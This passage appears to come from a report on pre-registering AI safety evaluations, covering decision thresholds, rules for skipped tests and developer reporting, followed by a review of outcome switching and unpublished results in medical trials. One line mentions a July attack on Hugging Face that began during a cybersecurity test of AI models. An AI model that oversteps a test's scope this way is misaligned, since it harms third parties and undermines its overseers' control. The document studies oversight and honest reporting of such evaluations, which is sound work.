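Kaur considers a clean result on AdvBench good evidence against harms that would show up in one answer in a hundred. But no benchmark of a practical size can rule out very rare and catastrophic harms, and Kaur thinks developers should say so and rely on other evidence. Nobody knows the true rates of the worst harms, so it is unclear which of them are too rare for a benchmark to rule out.

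These numbers assume that the attempts are independent. If the 60 attempts consisted of six requests, each paraphrased ten times, even a correlation of 0.1 within each group would make them equivalent to only about 32 independent attempts, and the upper limit would rise to about 9%. Kaur also points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial.

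One trial can still be very informative if the method distinguishes well between dangerous and acceptable models. If a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure reduces the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold, because failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model. If the campaign would also have succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, but developers can measure the success rate against dangerous models by running the same campaign on a reference model known to be capable. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models and almost never report the result.

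### A rule with three zones

A single line between "safe" and "dangerous" forces every score onto one side, even when the evidence is too weak to tell which side it belongs on. Drawing two lines and deciding in advance what happens between them is more honest. Some developers already have a kind of middle zone. Google has a gap between its alert thresholds and its critical levels, and Meta has a provisional "high" rating. Google's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also lets staff move the alert thresholds if progress is so fast that the "safety buffer is no longer adequate".

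Here is a complete rule for an imaginary test of 100 hacking tasks. The 20% and 50% thresholds are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own, for example by comparison with human experts.

| Zone | Evidence | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | The whole 95% confidence interval is below 20%, and a reference model known to be capable scores above 50% with the same method | The developer may release the model without the extra mitigations |
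| Unclear | Anything else, including an unfinished test | The developer treats the threshold as crossed and applies the mitigations. Staff may run the follow-up tests named in the plan. Releasing without the mitigations requires a log entry with reasons and a named approver |
| Ruled in | The whole interval is above 50% | The developer applies the mitigations, and a better score on some other test cannot reverse this |

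A model that solves 15 of the 100 tasks scores below 20%, but its confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 23%, so the result is unclear. If the model solved 60 of 400 tasks, the score would still be 15%, but the interval would narrow to about 12% to 19% and rule out the danger. The developer therefore has a reason to run a bigger test. Without the rule for unclear results, it would have a reason to run a small or half-hearted test, which is less likely to find anything. The reference model guards against half-hearted testing, because a method must get a good score from that capable model before it can be used to clear a new one.

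The case for a cautious default comes from comparing the harm done by the two possible mistakes. Kaur supposes that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It then makes sense to release only if the odds of danger are below 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, the ninefold reduction from one good testing campaign leaves them at 1 to 9, and it would take three independent campaigns to get below 1 to 100. If the cautious option is to add a filter rather than delay release, caution does less harm, so the odds of danger should have to be even lower before release without the filter. People will disagree about the starting odds and the relative harms, but if the developer writes down its estimates, outsiders can at least see where they disagree.

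Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue for a stricter default in *Declare and Justify*. They want regulators to require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as the assumption that testers have found everything the model can do, and to stop development if they cannot justify them. They also argue that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for AI systems that might cause harm on their own. If they are right, the rule would halt much of frontier AI development now, so no company is likely to adopt it voluntarily.

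Even the milder default can be hard to apply. Anthropic could apply it to Claude Opus 4 because it had suitable safeguards ready. Where no mitigation exists, treating a threshold as crossed means holding the model back, and staff would feel the pressure Karnofsky described to conclude that the model lacks the ability. Setting the score cutoffs early doesn't remove this pressure, but it moves some of it to a time when nobody knows the scores. The obvious way to cheat would then be to set the cutoffs too high, which outsiders can check for before the release if they can see the plan.

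### When a developer may skip a test

If a skipped test counted as a pass, none of this would work. If no developer could ever skip one, staff would waste time on tests that no longer tell them anything. The plan should therefore list acceptable reasons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, do something similar for comparisons with human experts. A developer may leave one out if it would be infeasible or uninformative, provided it explains why. Extending the idea to whole tests gives a list like this:

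- The model has failed an easier test of something that any real attack would require.
- The developer has already applied the mitigations, and no higher threshold is in question.
- The model differs little from one that the same test ruled out, and the developer states how much more capable it expects the new one to be.
- Earlier models have already reached the test's maximum score, and the plan names a harder replacement.
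- Running the test would be illegal or dangerous, and an independent body, such as a government AI institute, confirms this.

Under this list, Google could have skipped new biological tests for the upgraded Deep Think only by showing that the upgrade was small, which would have been difficult because its reasoning scores had risen so much.

The list excludes approaching release dates and technical trouble because, although they may be good reasons not to run a test, they are not evidence about the model. A result missing for either reason should count as unclear. Sometimes a developer can show that the missing tests would not change the conclusion. For example, OpenAI did not run six of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges on GPT-5.3-Codex. It could have counted all six as successes, which would have raised the score by at most 15 percentage points, and checked whether its conclusion still held.

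### What developers publish now

Several of STREAM's 28 criteria would make a plan like this visible. Under STREAM, developers should state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they set those ranges before running the test. They should give falsification conditions, meaning results that would have changed their conclusion, and say whether they registered these publicly or with a credible third party. They should also report how long the safety team had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements. In the standard's model answer, three of eight team members dissent, outside experts review the dispute, and leadership hears both sides. If a similar rule about disagreements had covered ChatGPT's personality, OpenAI would have had to mention its testers' unease about GPT-4o on the day of release.

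STREAM grades only how an evaluation is reported, so a developer could score well with a very poor evaluation by describing it fully. It also lets developers withhold sensitive details if they show them to an independent body that vouches for them.

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, used it to score three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, and invited the companies to comment on the scores. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven, which included concrete falsification conditions. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but neither explained how the results would combine to produce a different verdict.

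Reed and colleagues recommend a form of pre-registration in which developers publish an "indicative" set of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, but remain free to revise their interpretation. This is weaker than a binding rule, but it would have been enough to reveal the gap in OpenAI's judgement on long-range autonomy. The three reports are now about a year and a half old, so the scores are a baseline and don't assess current practice.

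The more recent *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of evaluations in less depth, with a public database of about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Its reporting framework calls for a protocol before the test begins, but the database records mostly what developers and testers have published, and leaves decisions made along the way to separate pre-registration systems. The database's field for a pre-registration link is empty for every benchmark. This doesn't prove that nobody pre-registers, because the project created the field itself and evaluators may not know about it. However, 96.5% of the results also lack at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test.

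### A trial that followed its plan

The most thorough pre-registered safety evaluation so far comes from outside the AI companies. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks with harmless materials. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best models of the day, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The researchers registered the trial before it began and named completion of three core tasks as the primary outcome.

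In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. A headline could have been alarming if it led with cell culture or reassuring if it led with the three core tasks. Because Hong and colleagues named the primary outcome in advance, readers know which result was the planned test and which was a clue to follow up.

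The planned test gave an unclear result. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's relative success rate ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. If a developer had registered a rule that a doubling would be dangerous, this result would belong in the middle zone, but reporting only "no significant difference" would make it look like a pass.

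The plan also went through several changes. The researchers replaced one statistical test with another that suits small numbers. After the laboratory work had ended, they lowered the pass mark for the virus task fivefold because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. The people who made that decision did not yet know who had used AI, which eases the concern that they chose the new mark to favour a result. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the trial, and participants could use them at once. Hong and colleagues disclosed all of this, and labelled a later analysis that pooled the tasks as post hoc, meaning they designed it after seeing the data. It suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

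An AI developer could not run a trial like this for every release. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, companies had replaced the models it tested, and today's are far more capable. But the laboratory work, not the registration, took eight weeks, and a developer could register a plan for a quick automated test in an afternoon.

### When a model surprises its testers

The most serious objection to pre-registering evaluations is that nobody can plan tests for abilities they do not expect. Developers often do not know what a model can do until they test it, and Barnett and Thiergart quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling predicting a new model's abilities "a fun guessing game". The July attack on Hugging Face began during a cybersecurity test, and how the models got the answers mattered more than their scores. A team that ran only its planned tests would miss some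 of the most important evidence.

Pre-registration allows unplanned tests. Researchers in other fields separate planned tests, which can confirm or refute a claim, from exploratory ones, which look for something new. They may run as many exploratory tests as they like if they label them. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a study of AI agents, labels each analysis as declared before the data existed, declared before the relevant data but after other data, or devised after the fact. The middle label would be useful to AI developers, who usually design tests for a new model after seeing how a slightly older version behaves.

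For safety decisions, a worrying exploratory result should be able to move a model from "ruled out" to "unclear", but a reassuring one should not be able to move it back until staff have repeated the test under a registered plan. The rule is asymmetric because a developer with a product to launch has a motive to look for reassuring results, and will find some if it runs enough unplanned tests. The rule will produce false alarms, and the developer will have to respond to each with a follow-up test or temporary mitigations. Under this rule, the GPT-4o testers' feeling that something was slightly off would have been enough to trigger another look.

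Plans can also change. STREAM lets developers reinterpret results after registration if they acknowledge it. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) required every change to be logged with reasons, and an unlogged change would void the decision rule. If staff change a method after seeing the results, they can publish the outcome under both versions, as *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* did after replacing the program that read its models' answers.

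The same approach works for tests that are planned but never run. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether AI models leave out important medical information, includes a table that compares each registered analysis with the one the researchers ran. The row for checking the automated grading against doctors' judgements reads "Registered check not run". The planned comparison had data for only seven responses. A reader of an ordinary system card would never have learned of this embarrassing gap.

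An outsider can make this comparison only if the developer no longer controls the plan. The honesty study's rules entered its code repository 18 seconds before the main run began, and the run's log recorded which version of the rules it used. This is good evidence that the rules came before that run, but it doesn't rule out earlier trials of the test. A developer could instead file its plan with a government AI institute, which would also keep sensitive test questions out of public view. Or it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan and reveal the text later, though it would need to prove that it had not published fingerprints of several plans and revealed the most convenient one. Somebody also has to compare the plan with the final report, because medical researchers have often changed registered outcomes without saying so.

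## Outcome switching: how often registered plans are quietly changed

Medical researchers have compared trial plans with published results for more than twenty years, and the two often don't match. Since 2005, the member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient as a condition of publication. American and European laws also require registration for most trials of drugs and devices. Outsiders who compared registry entries with the published papers often found outcome switching, in which researchers report different outcomes from those they registered, or change which outcomes are primary, without saying so.

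### The forms of switching

A trial usually has one or two primary outcomes and a longer list of secondary ones. Most studies of switching look for five changes:

- Demotion: a registered primary outcome appears in the paper as a secondary one.
- Omission: a registered primary outcome does not appear at all.
- Introduction: the paper has a primary outcome that the registry entry does not mention.
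- Promotion: a registered secondary outcome becomes primary.
- Changed timing: the researchers report the outcome at a different date from the one they registered.

Researchers can also keep an outcome's name and redefine it, for example by reporting how many patients improved instead of the average improvement.

For example, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared a hepatitis C drug trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in late 2015 with its registry entry. They found problems with a primary outcome and with secondary outcomes.

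| What the researchers registered | What the paper reported | Form |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients stopped treatment because of side effects, as one of two primary outcomes | The number, 1 of 624, as a secondary outcome | Demotion |
| Whether patients were free of the virus four weeks after treatment ended | Results for the fourth week of treatment instead | Omission |
| How many patients had too little virus to measure, at up to eight weeks | Results at two and four weeks only | Changed timing |
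| How far the amount of virus fell from its starting level | The average starting level, with no later average to compare it with | Omission |

The demoted result favored the drug, so nobody had an obvious motive to play it down. But readers of the paper could not tell that side effects had originally been one of the trial's two primary outcomes.

### How often it happens, and in whose favour

Until 2004 the direct evidence consisted of individual cases. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) went through the paper files of two Danish ethics committees, which had approved the plans of 274 randomised trials in 1994 and 1995. Researchers had completed and published 102 of these. In 82 trials the plan or the paper named a primary outcome, and in 51 of those (62%) the two differed in a major way. Researchers had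 demoted a primary outcome in 26 trials, omitted one in 20, promoted another outcome to primary in 12 and added a new primary outcome in 11, with more than one of these changes in some trials. They had formally amended a primary outcome with the ethics committee in only two trials.

Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although the documents of all 42 trials showed that they had.

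Chan and colleagues compared outcomes within each trial to see whether the omissions followed a pattern. For measures of benefit, the odds that researchers had reported a result in full were 2.4 times as high for significant results (those that chance alone would seldom produce) as for non-significant ones. For measures of harm, they were 4.7 times as high. The bias was therefore towards results that showed a difference, not necessarily those that favoured the treatment. Only 50 trials could be used in the comparison for benefits and 18 in the one for harms.

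Later studies used registries. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) looked at trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, mostly from prominent journals. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed that study and 26 others. *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting* (Fleming, Koletsi and colleagues, 2015) covered six months of trials in five leading journals. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) covered cancer drug trials that used indirect measures, such as tumour growth, in place of survival. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022) covered recent trials of that disease. *Transparency and reporting characteristics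 of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) covered drug trials from the pandemic.

In the table below, a switch favours significance if, for example, the researchers brought in a significant primary outcome or dropped a non-significant one.

| Study | Trials with a changed primary outcome | Could the direction be judged? | Did the changes favour significance? |
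|---|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues | 46 of 147 (31%) | In 23 trials | Yes in 19 (83%) |
| Jones and colleagues | Median of 31% across 27 studies | In eight studies, and often for only some of the trials | Yes in a median of 50% |
| Fleming and colleagues | 25 of 137 (18%) | Only by comparing trials with and without changes | No link: 48% of changed trials had a significant primary result, against 49% of the others |
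| Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado | 39 of 216 (18%) | Not judged | Unknown |
| Pellat and colleagues | 23 of 101 (23%) | In 16 trials | Yes in 6 (38%) |
| Kapp and colleagues | 104 (49% of those compared) | Not judged | Unknown |

It is often impossible to judge whether a change favoured significant results, because the paper gives no result for the omitted outcome. Even when the direction is clear, a figure like 38% or 50% is hard to interpret because some changes would favour significance by chance. Fleming and colleagues avoided this problem by including a comparison group, but they acknowledge that, because only 25 trials had changed outcomes, they could easily have missed a real difference.

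Papers rarely disclose that an outcome was switched. None of the 23 colorectal cancer papers with a switched outcome mentioned the change, and Kapp and colleagues found a disclosure in only 16 of their 104 cases. They also compared early drafts of COVID-19 papers with the versions that journals later published, and found that peer review had barely improved most aspects of reporting.

Recent figures show no improvement. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, November 2026), a literature review, cites a 2023 meta-analysis of 89 articles, which found that about a third of studies had changed a primary outcome, and a 2025 study that found suspected reporting bias in 138 of 287 trials. In the 2025 study, significant outcomes were more than three times as likely as non-significant ones to be reported. A 2024 study of 82 stroke trials found some form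 of selective reporting in 72. Papers with negative findings tended to omit or demote outcomes, while papers with positive findings tended to add or promote them.

Prieto and colleagues did not search systematically, so they may have missed studies with less striking results, but they do report one such study. Its researchers took 600 trials from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence, and could find a protocol or registry entry for only 123. They judged that 110 of these had no risk of bias in the primary outcome and only six had a high risk. The gap between six in 123 and 138 in 287 is partly a matter of definition, because judging bias means deciding why a paper differs from its plan, whereas two people can usually agree on whether it differs. The evidence supports an estimate that the primary outcome differs from the plan in roughly a third of studies. Researchers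 changed the outcome because of their results in a smaller share, but nobody knows how much smaller.

### The COMPare project

Most of these studies examined papers that had been out for some time. Ben Goldacre and a team at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine tried to correct the record while the papers were new. Their project, COMPare, covered every trial that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that call on authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change.

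For each trial, one researcher looked for a protocol (the full plan) from before the trial began, and used the registry entry if there wasn't one. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. This took between one and seven hours per trial. If the authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, whatever the reason for the change.

Across the 67 trials, authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per paper without saying they were new. Goldacre's team found that 58 papers needed correcting and sent the journals a letter about each.

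| Journal | Trials | Trials with an unreported primary outcome | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 online, of which 2 also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 2 | 11 | None |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 4 | 20 | 16 in print, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 1 | 20 | None |
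| Total | 67 | 13 | 58 | 23, of which 18 in print |

*The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to send letters and took more than six months to print some of them. Only one of the 58 papers had its outcomes formally corrected, by the *BMJ*.

Editors at the *New England Journal* defended themselves by saying that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", that they lacked the space to print every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. *JAMA*'s editors also cited limited space, and thought that inaccurate registry entries were mainly a problem for the people who run the registries. Limited space is a weak excuse, because the same papers included so many unplanned outcomes.

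*Annals* objected at the greatest length. Its editors published a critique arguing that plans can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This misses the point, because CONSORT allows changes if authors declare them. The editors also said they trusted protocols more than registries, but none of their five trials had a public protocol that predated the trial. One paper listed its protocol as available on request. When Goldacre's team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential, and *Annals* corrected the statement. In April 2016 the journal began requiring protocols to publish alongside trials, a change it said it had already planned.

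Twenty groups of trial authors also replied, and Goldacre and colleagues analysed their letters in a companion paper. One group blamed the word limit for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, although it had included 16 unplanned results in the same paper. Another said it had made clear that pneumonia diagnosed by a physician was not a primary outcome, although it had called this the "co-primary outcome" in its paper. Others said they should be trusted because they had no wish to manipulate anything. Three groups wrongly thought their mistake was not going back to update the registry to match the paper, and apologised for that. Only eight of the 58 groups clearly admitted a specific discrepancy.

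The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who tested drugs for stubborn high blood pressure, had a stronger reply. They said they had fixed their outcomes before they learned which patients had received which drug. If so, the results could hardly have guided their choice. Goldacre and colleagues answer that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after a trial starts. They are right about the rule, but a change made blind is much less worrying than one made after seeing the results.

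Another group complained that COMPare counts each measurement date as a separate outcome, so two questionnaires given over two years had produced 21 undeclared outcomes. The rule exists because authors who measure on many dates can report the one with the best result. But it also means that the 58 papers include trivial lapses along with serious ones. The 13 trials with a missing primary outcome are a better guide to how much readers may have been harmed, and their share, 19%, is lower than in most earlier studies.

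Goldacre and colleagues were also judging a dispute they were part of. However, they put every coding sheet online, where annoyed editors and authors had good reason to look for mistakes. They acknowledge two errors among 756 discrepancies. Editors at the *New England Journal* sent journalists a list of six supposed errors about the hepatitis C trial, but they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it.

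The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes, with 27 of 28 correctly reported, although it rejected every letter. Most of its trials also had public pre-trial protocols. The number of trials is small, but a journal's willingness to print criticism seems to be a poor guide to how accurate its papers are.

### How researchers defeat a registry

A registry entry is only useful if it is early, precise and stable. Many entries fail on at least one count.

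Researchers who register after a trial has begun may already have seen some results, and those who register after it has ended can copy the outcomes from their draft paper. In either case, the registry won't show any earlier switch. Jones and colleagues found six studies that reported on timing in detail, and in the median study only 15% of trials had registered before enrolment. Practice has improved since, but not everywhere. Of the COVID-19 trials, 56% registered in time, as did about half of the colorectal cancer trials. In a 2024 study of exercise for back pain that Prieto and colleagues cite, the figure was 23%. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found switching in 24% of the cancer trials that registered late and 14% of those that registered on time. Chance could explain this gap, but the rate for late trials is probably too low because it excludes any change made before registration.

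A vague registry entry lets researchers choose how to define their outcome later. Jones and colleagues found that a median of 15% of registry entries had an undefined or unclear primary outcome. Even naming the outcome clearly may not be enough if its definition is left open. In a 2018 case study, researchers reanalysed one trial using eight definitions of the same bleeding outcome. The treatment appeared to cut the odds of bleeding by 77% under one definition and by only 6% under another. The p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such a result, ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. An entry that said only "bleeding" would have allowed the original researchers to pick a definition for its result, though they may not have done so.

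Some researchers have several plans at once, so a paper that matches any one of them can appear to have followed the plan. The PATHWAY-2 trial, for example, had three different sets of outcomes from about the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

Finally, researchers can edit the entry. The old versions stay available, but if the researchers have updated the entry to fit the paper, an outsider who reads only the current version will see a match. Jones and colleagues noticed that studies using the current entry found changes in a median of 26% of trials, compared with 41% for studies using the entry from before enrolment.

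In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) downloaded every past version of the registry entries for 1,746 trials at German university hospitals and compared a random sample of 292 with the published papers. In 55% of the sample, the primary outcome had changed at some point after the trial began. In 14%, the latest entry agreed with the paper, and the change was visible only in the edit history. Of all 1,746 trials, 8% had an edit to the primary outcome after the results were published.

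Of the 161 trials in the sample with any change, only two had papers that mentioned it. The 55% figure is high partly because it includes small changes of detail. Major changes, such as adding or dropping a primary outcome, affected 23%. Holst and colleagues did not have the data to judge how many changes favoured a particular result.

Edits to a registry entry don't prove bad conduct, and counting them can be unfair to careful researchers. Huić, Marušić and Marušić (2011), in *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, studied entries for trials published in leading journals. Of the 31 trials that registered before recruiting patients, 20 later made major edits, compared with 11 of the 118 that registered afterwards. The late trials had less time left to change their entries, which could explain why they look more stable. Holst and colleagues found more edits in trials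 with industry sponsors, and suggest that these sponsors may keep their entries more up to date.

### Innocent reasons for a change

Some changes improve a trial. *Effectiveness of a childhood obesity prevention programme delivered through schools* reports a trial whose researchers had registered the share of overweight or obese children as a primary outcome. Before measuring any children, they made that a secondary outcome and replaced it with a score for how far each child's weight for height was from the norm. The score made the trial more sensitive because it could detect a child slimming slightly without dropping below the overweight threshold. The researchers never updated the registry, so a simple comparison with the paper would count one primary outcome as demoted and another as newly introduced. But they explained the change in the paper and marked the differences in its tables,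 which is all that CONSORT requires.

Fleming and colleagues list other legitimate reasons for changing outcomes, such as a pilot study, trouble recruiting patients, or advice from the committee that monitors a trial's data. Some changes are accidental. One group that replied to COMPare had not reported a liver test because some blood samples had spoiled, and another had left an outcome out of its analysis plan by mistake. Researchers also sometimes save an outcome for a second paper.

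Authors also openly give less respectable reasons. Chan and colleagues got explanations for unreported measures of benefit in 23 trials. Authors cited lack of space, lack of clinical importance and lack of statistical significance seven times each. The same three reasons were among the most common in a second survey, *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*. Omitting a result because it was not significant is the bias that registration is meant to expose, and some researchers who did so seem not to have known it was a problem.

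### What switching would look like in an AI evaluation

AI developers seldom publish plans for their evaluations, so outsiders currently have little to compare the reported results with. If developers began to register their evaluations, outsiders could check whether the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones.

| Form | Example in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Demotion | The plan makes an attack on a whole simulated network the deciding test. The system card mentions the result in an appendix and bases its conclusion on simpler puzzles |
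| Omission | The plan lists five tests for biological weapons risk, and the system card covers four |
| Introduction | The developer bases its conclusion on a test that it chose after seeing how the model did on the others |
| Promotion | A multiple-choice quiz, planned as background, becomes the main evidence after a trial with human novices goes badly |
| Changed timing | The plan promises results for the final model, and the developer reports scores from before the last round of training |
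| Redefinition | The plan counts a task as solved if the model succeeds once in ten tries, and the report counts only first tries |
| Late registration | Staff try the tests on a nearly finished model and then file the plan |
| Vague entry | The plan says only that the developer "will assess cyber capabilities" |
| Edited entry | The developer revises the plan on its website after testing and removes the old version |

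Several of these changes would be hard to detect unless every plan had to name its deciding test. Trials have primary outcomes, but a developer may report dozens of scores in a system card without identifying which mattered most, so readers can't tell whether a test has been demoted. Redefinition will probably be the most common form, because a developer can change the prompts, the number of tries or the treatment of refusals without renaming the test.

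Developers usually hope to find no dangerous abilities, so a checker would ask whether each change made the model look less capable or its safeguards look stronger. Answering this requires the scores on both the original test and its replacement. Without both, many cases will stay undecided, as did half of the 46 cases that Mathieu and colleagues found.

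## Missing results and the duty to report them

An outsider can catch a switched outcome only by comparing the published paper with the plan. Sometimes researchers finish a trial and publish nothing. Journal readers can't notice or count these missing results unless they have a list of every trial that began.

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the failure to publish null results the "file drawer problem". *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes his worst case, in which journals are full of the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. About five will make the drug look effective. If journals publish only those five, doctors will read about five successes and no failures, even if every paper is honest and follows its registered plan. Doctors who knew about all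 100 trials would see that chance alone could explain the five successes.

### Antidepressant trials that never reached a journal

Rosenthal later worked on *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008), which measured the problem for antidepressants. The study took its list of trials from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell a medicine in the United States. A company must register every trial it intends to use to support its application, and fix the methods in advance. It must then submit the results with the raw data for the agency's statisticians to check, so the FDA's files on an approved drug include the trials that failed.

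Turner and colleagues found 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each. When they found none, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline. They compared the main result in each article with the FDA's verdict on the trial. They called a trial questionable if the FDA had judged it neither positive nor clearly negative.

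| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) positive. The FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so their size doesn't explain why they weren't published.

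The missing trials also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers often measure a drug's effect as the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. In the FDA's data, the effect was 0.31 across all 74 trials and 0.37 across the published ones. Using the journal articles' figures instead raises it to 0.41. Missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the inflation, and selective reporting within published papers for the other 0.04. The drugs still beat placebo on average, since the 95% confidence interval for all 74 trials ran from 0.27 to 0.35.

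Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had never submitted the missing papers or the journals had rejected them. A complete list shows how many results are missing, but someone still has to investigate why they are missing.

The follow-up *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were reported accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published, and two appeared only in a joint article that emphasised a positive pooled result.

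Five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone. Journals had published two trials of the drug, both successful, but the FDA had seven, five of which had failed. The drug's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. But for the two newest drugs, journals reported all 14 trials accurately.

The list of trials in the 2022 study gives no public registry number for any of the six unpublished trials, but it gives one for 22 of the other 24. Some of the six may have been too old, because journals began to require registration only in 2005. Anyone who searched the public registries for missing trials would probably have overlooked all six. The FDA knew about them because the companies needed its approval.

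Across the four newer drugs, the journals inflated the effect by 0.05, half as much as for the older ones. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but that check favors the companies because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registration and reporting probably played a major part in the improvement. They add that antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits and critical studies, so companies might have become more open without the rules.

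### What the American law requires

The most important of these rules, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, made registration a legal duty for many trials and added a duty to report results. According to Duke Health, the results requirement covers trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that are past the first phase of testing and have at least one American site. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that most of the roughly 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside the law, for example because they are observational or test a change in behaviour. Detailed regulations took effect on 18 January 2017.

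*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives two deadlines for a trial's sponsor, usually the company or university that started it. The sponsor must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. Sponsors post the results directly on ClinicalTrials.gov, so they cannot use a journal's rejection as an excuse for not reporting them.

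The one-year deadline is as important as the list. Without a deadline, a sponsor can always say it is still working on the results. Once the year is up, an outsider can call a result late without knowing the sponsor's motives.

### How many sponsors complied

Anderson and colleagues (2015) made the first large count of late results. According to the medical news site MDedge, they used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and that the law seemed to cover. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, counted again after the 2017 regulations. The breakdowns by sponsor come from Duke Health and Fierce Biotech.

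| | Anderson and colleagues | DeVito and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials due to report | 13,327 | 4,209 |
| Reported within a year | 13.4% | 40.9% |
| Reported at any time before the count | 38.3% | 63.8% |
| On time, industry | 17% | 50% |
| On time, US government | 8.1% (trials funded by the National Institutes of Health) | 31% |
| On time, others | 5.7% | 34% |

The first column makes sponsors look worse than they were, because the law allows some delays. HealthDay's *Most Clinical Trial Results Not Reported on Time to Government* reports that half the trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, and 45% of academic trials, had met the requirements or had a legally acceptable reason to wait. The two studies also selected their trials differently, so the rise from 13.4% to 40.9% is only a rough measure of progress. DeVito and colleagues found no further improvement after July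 2018.

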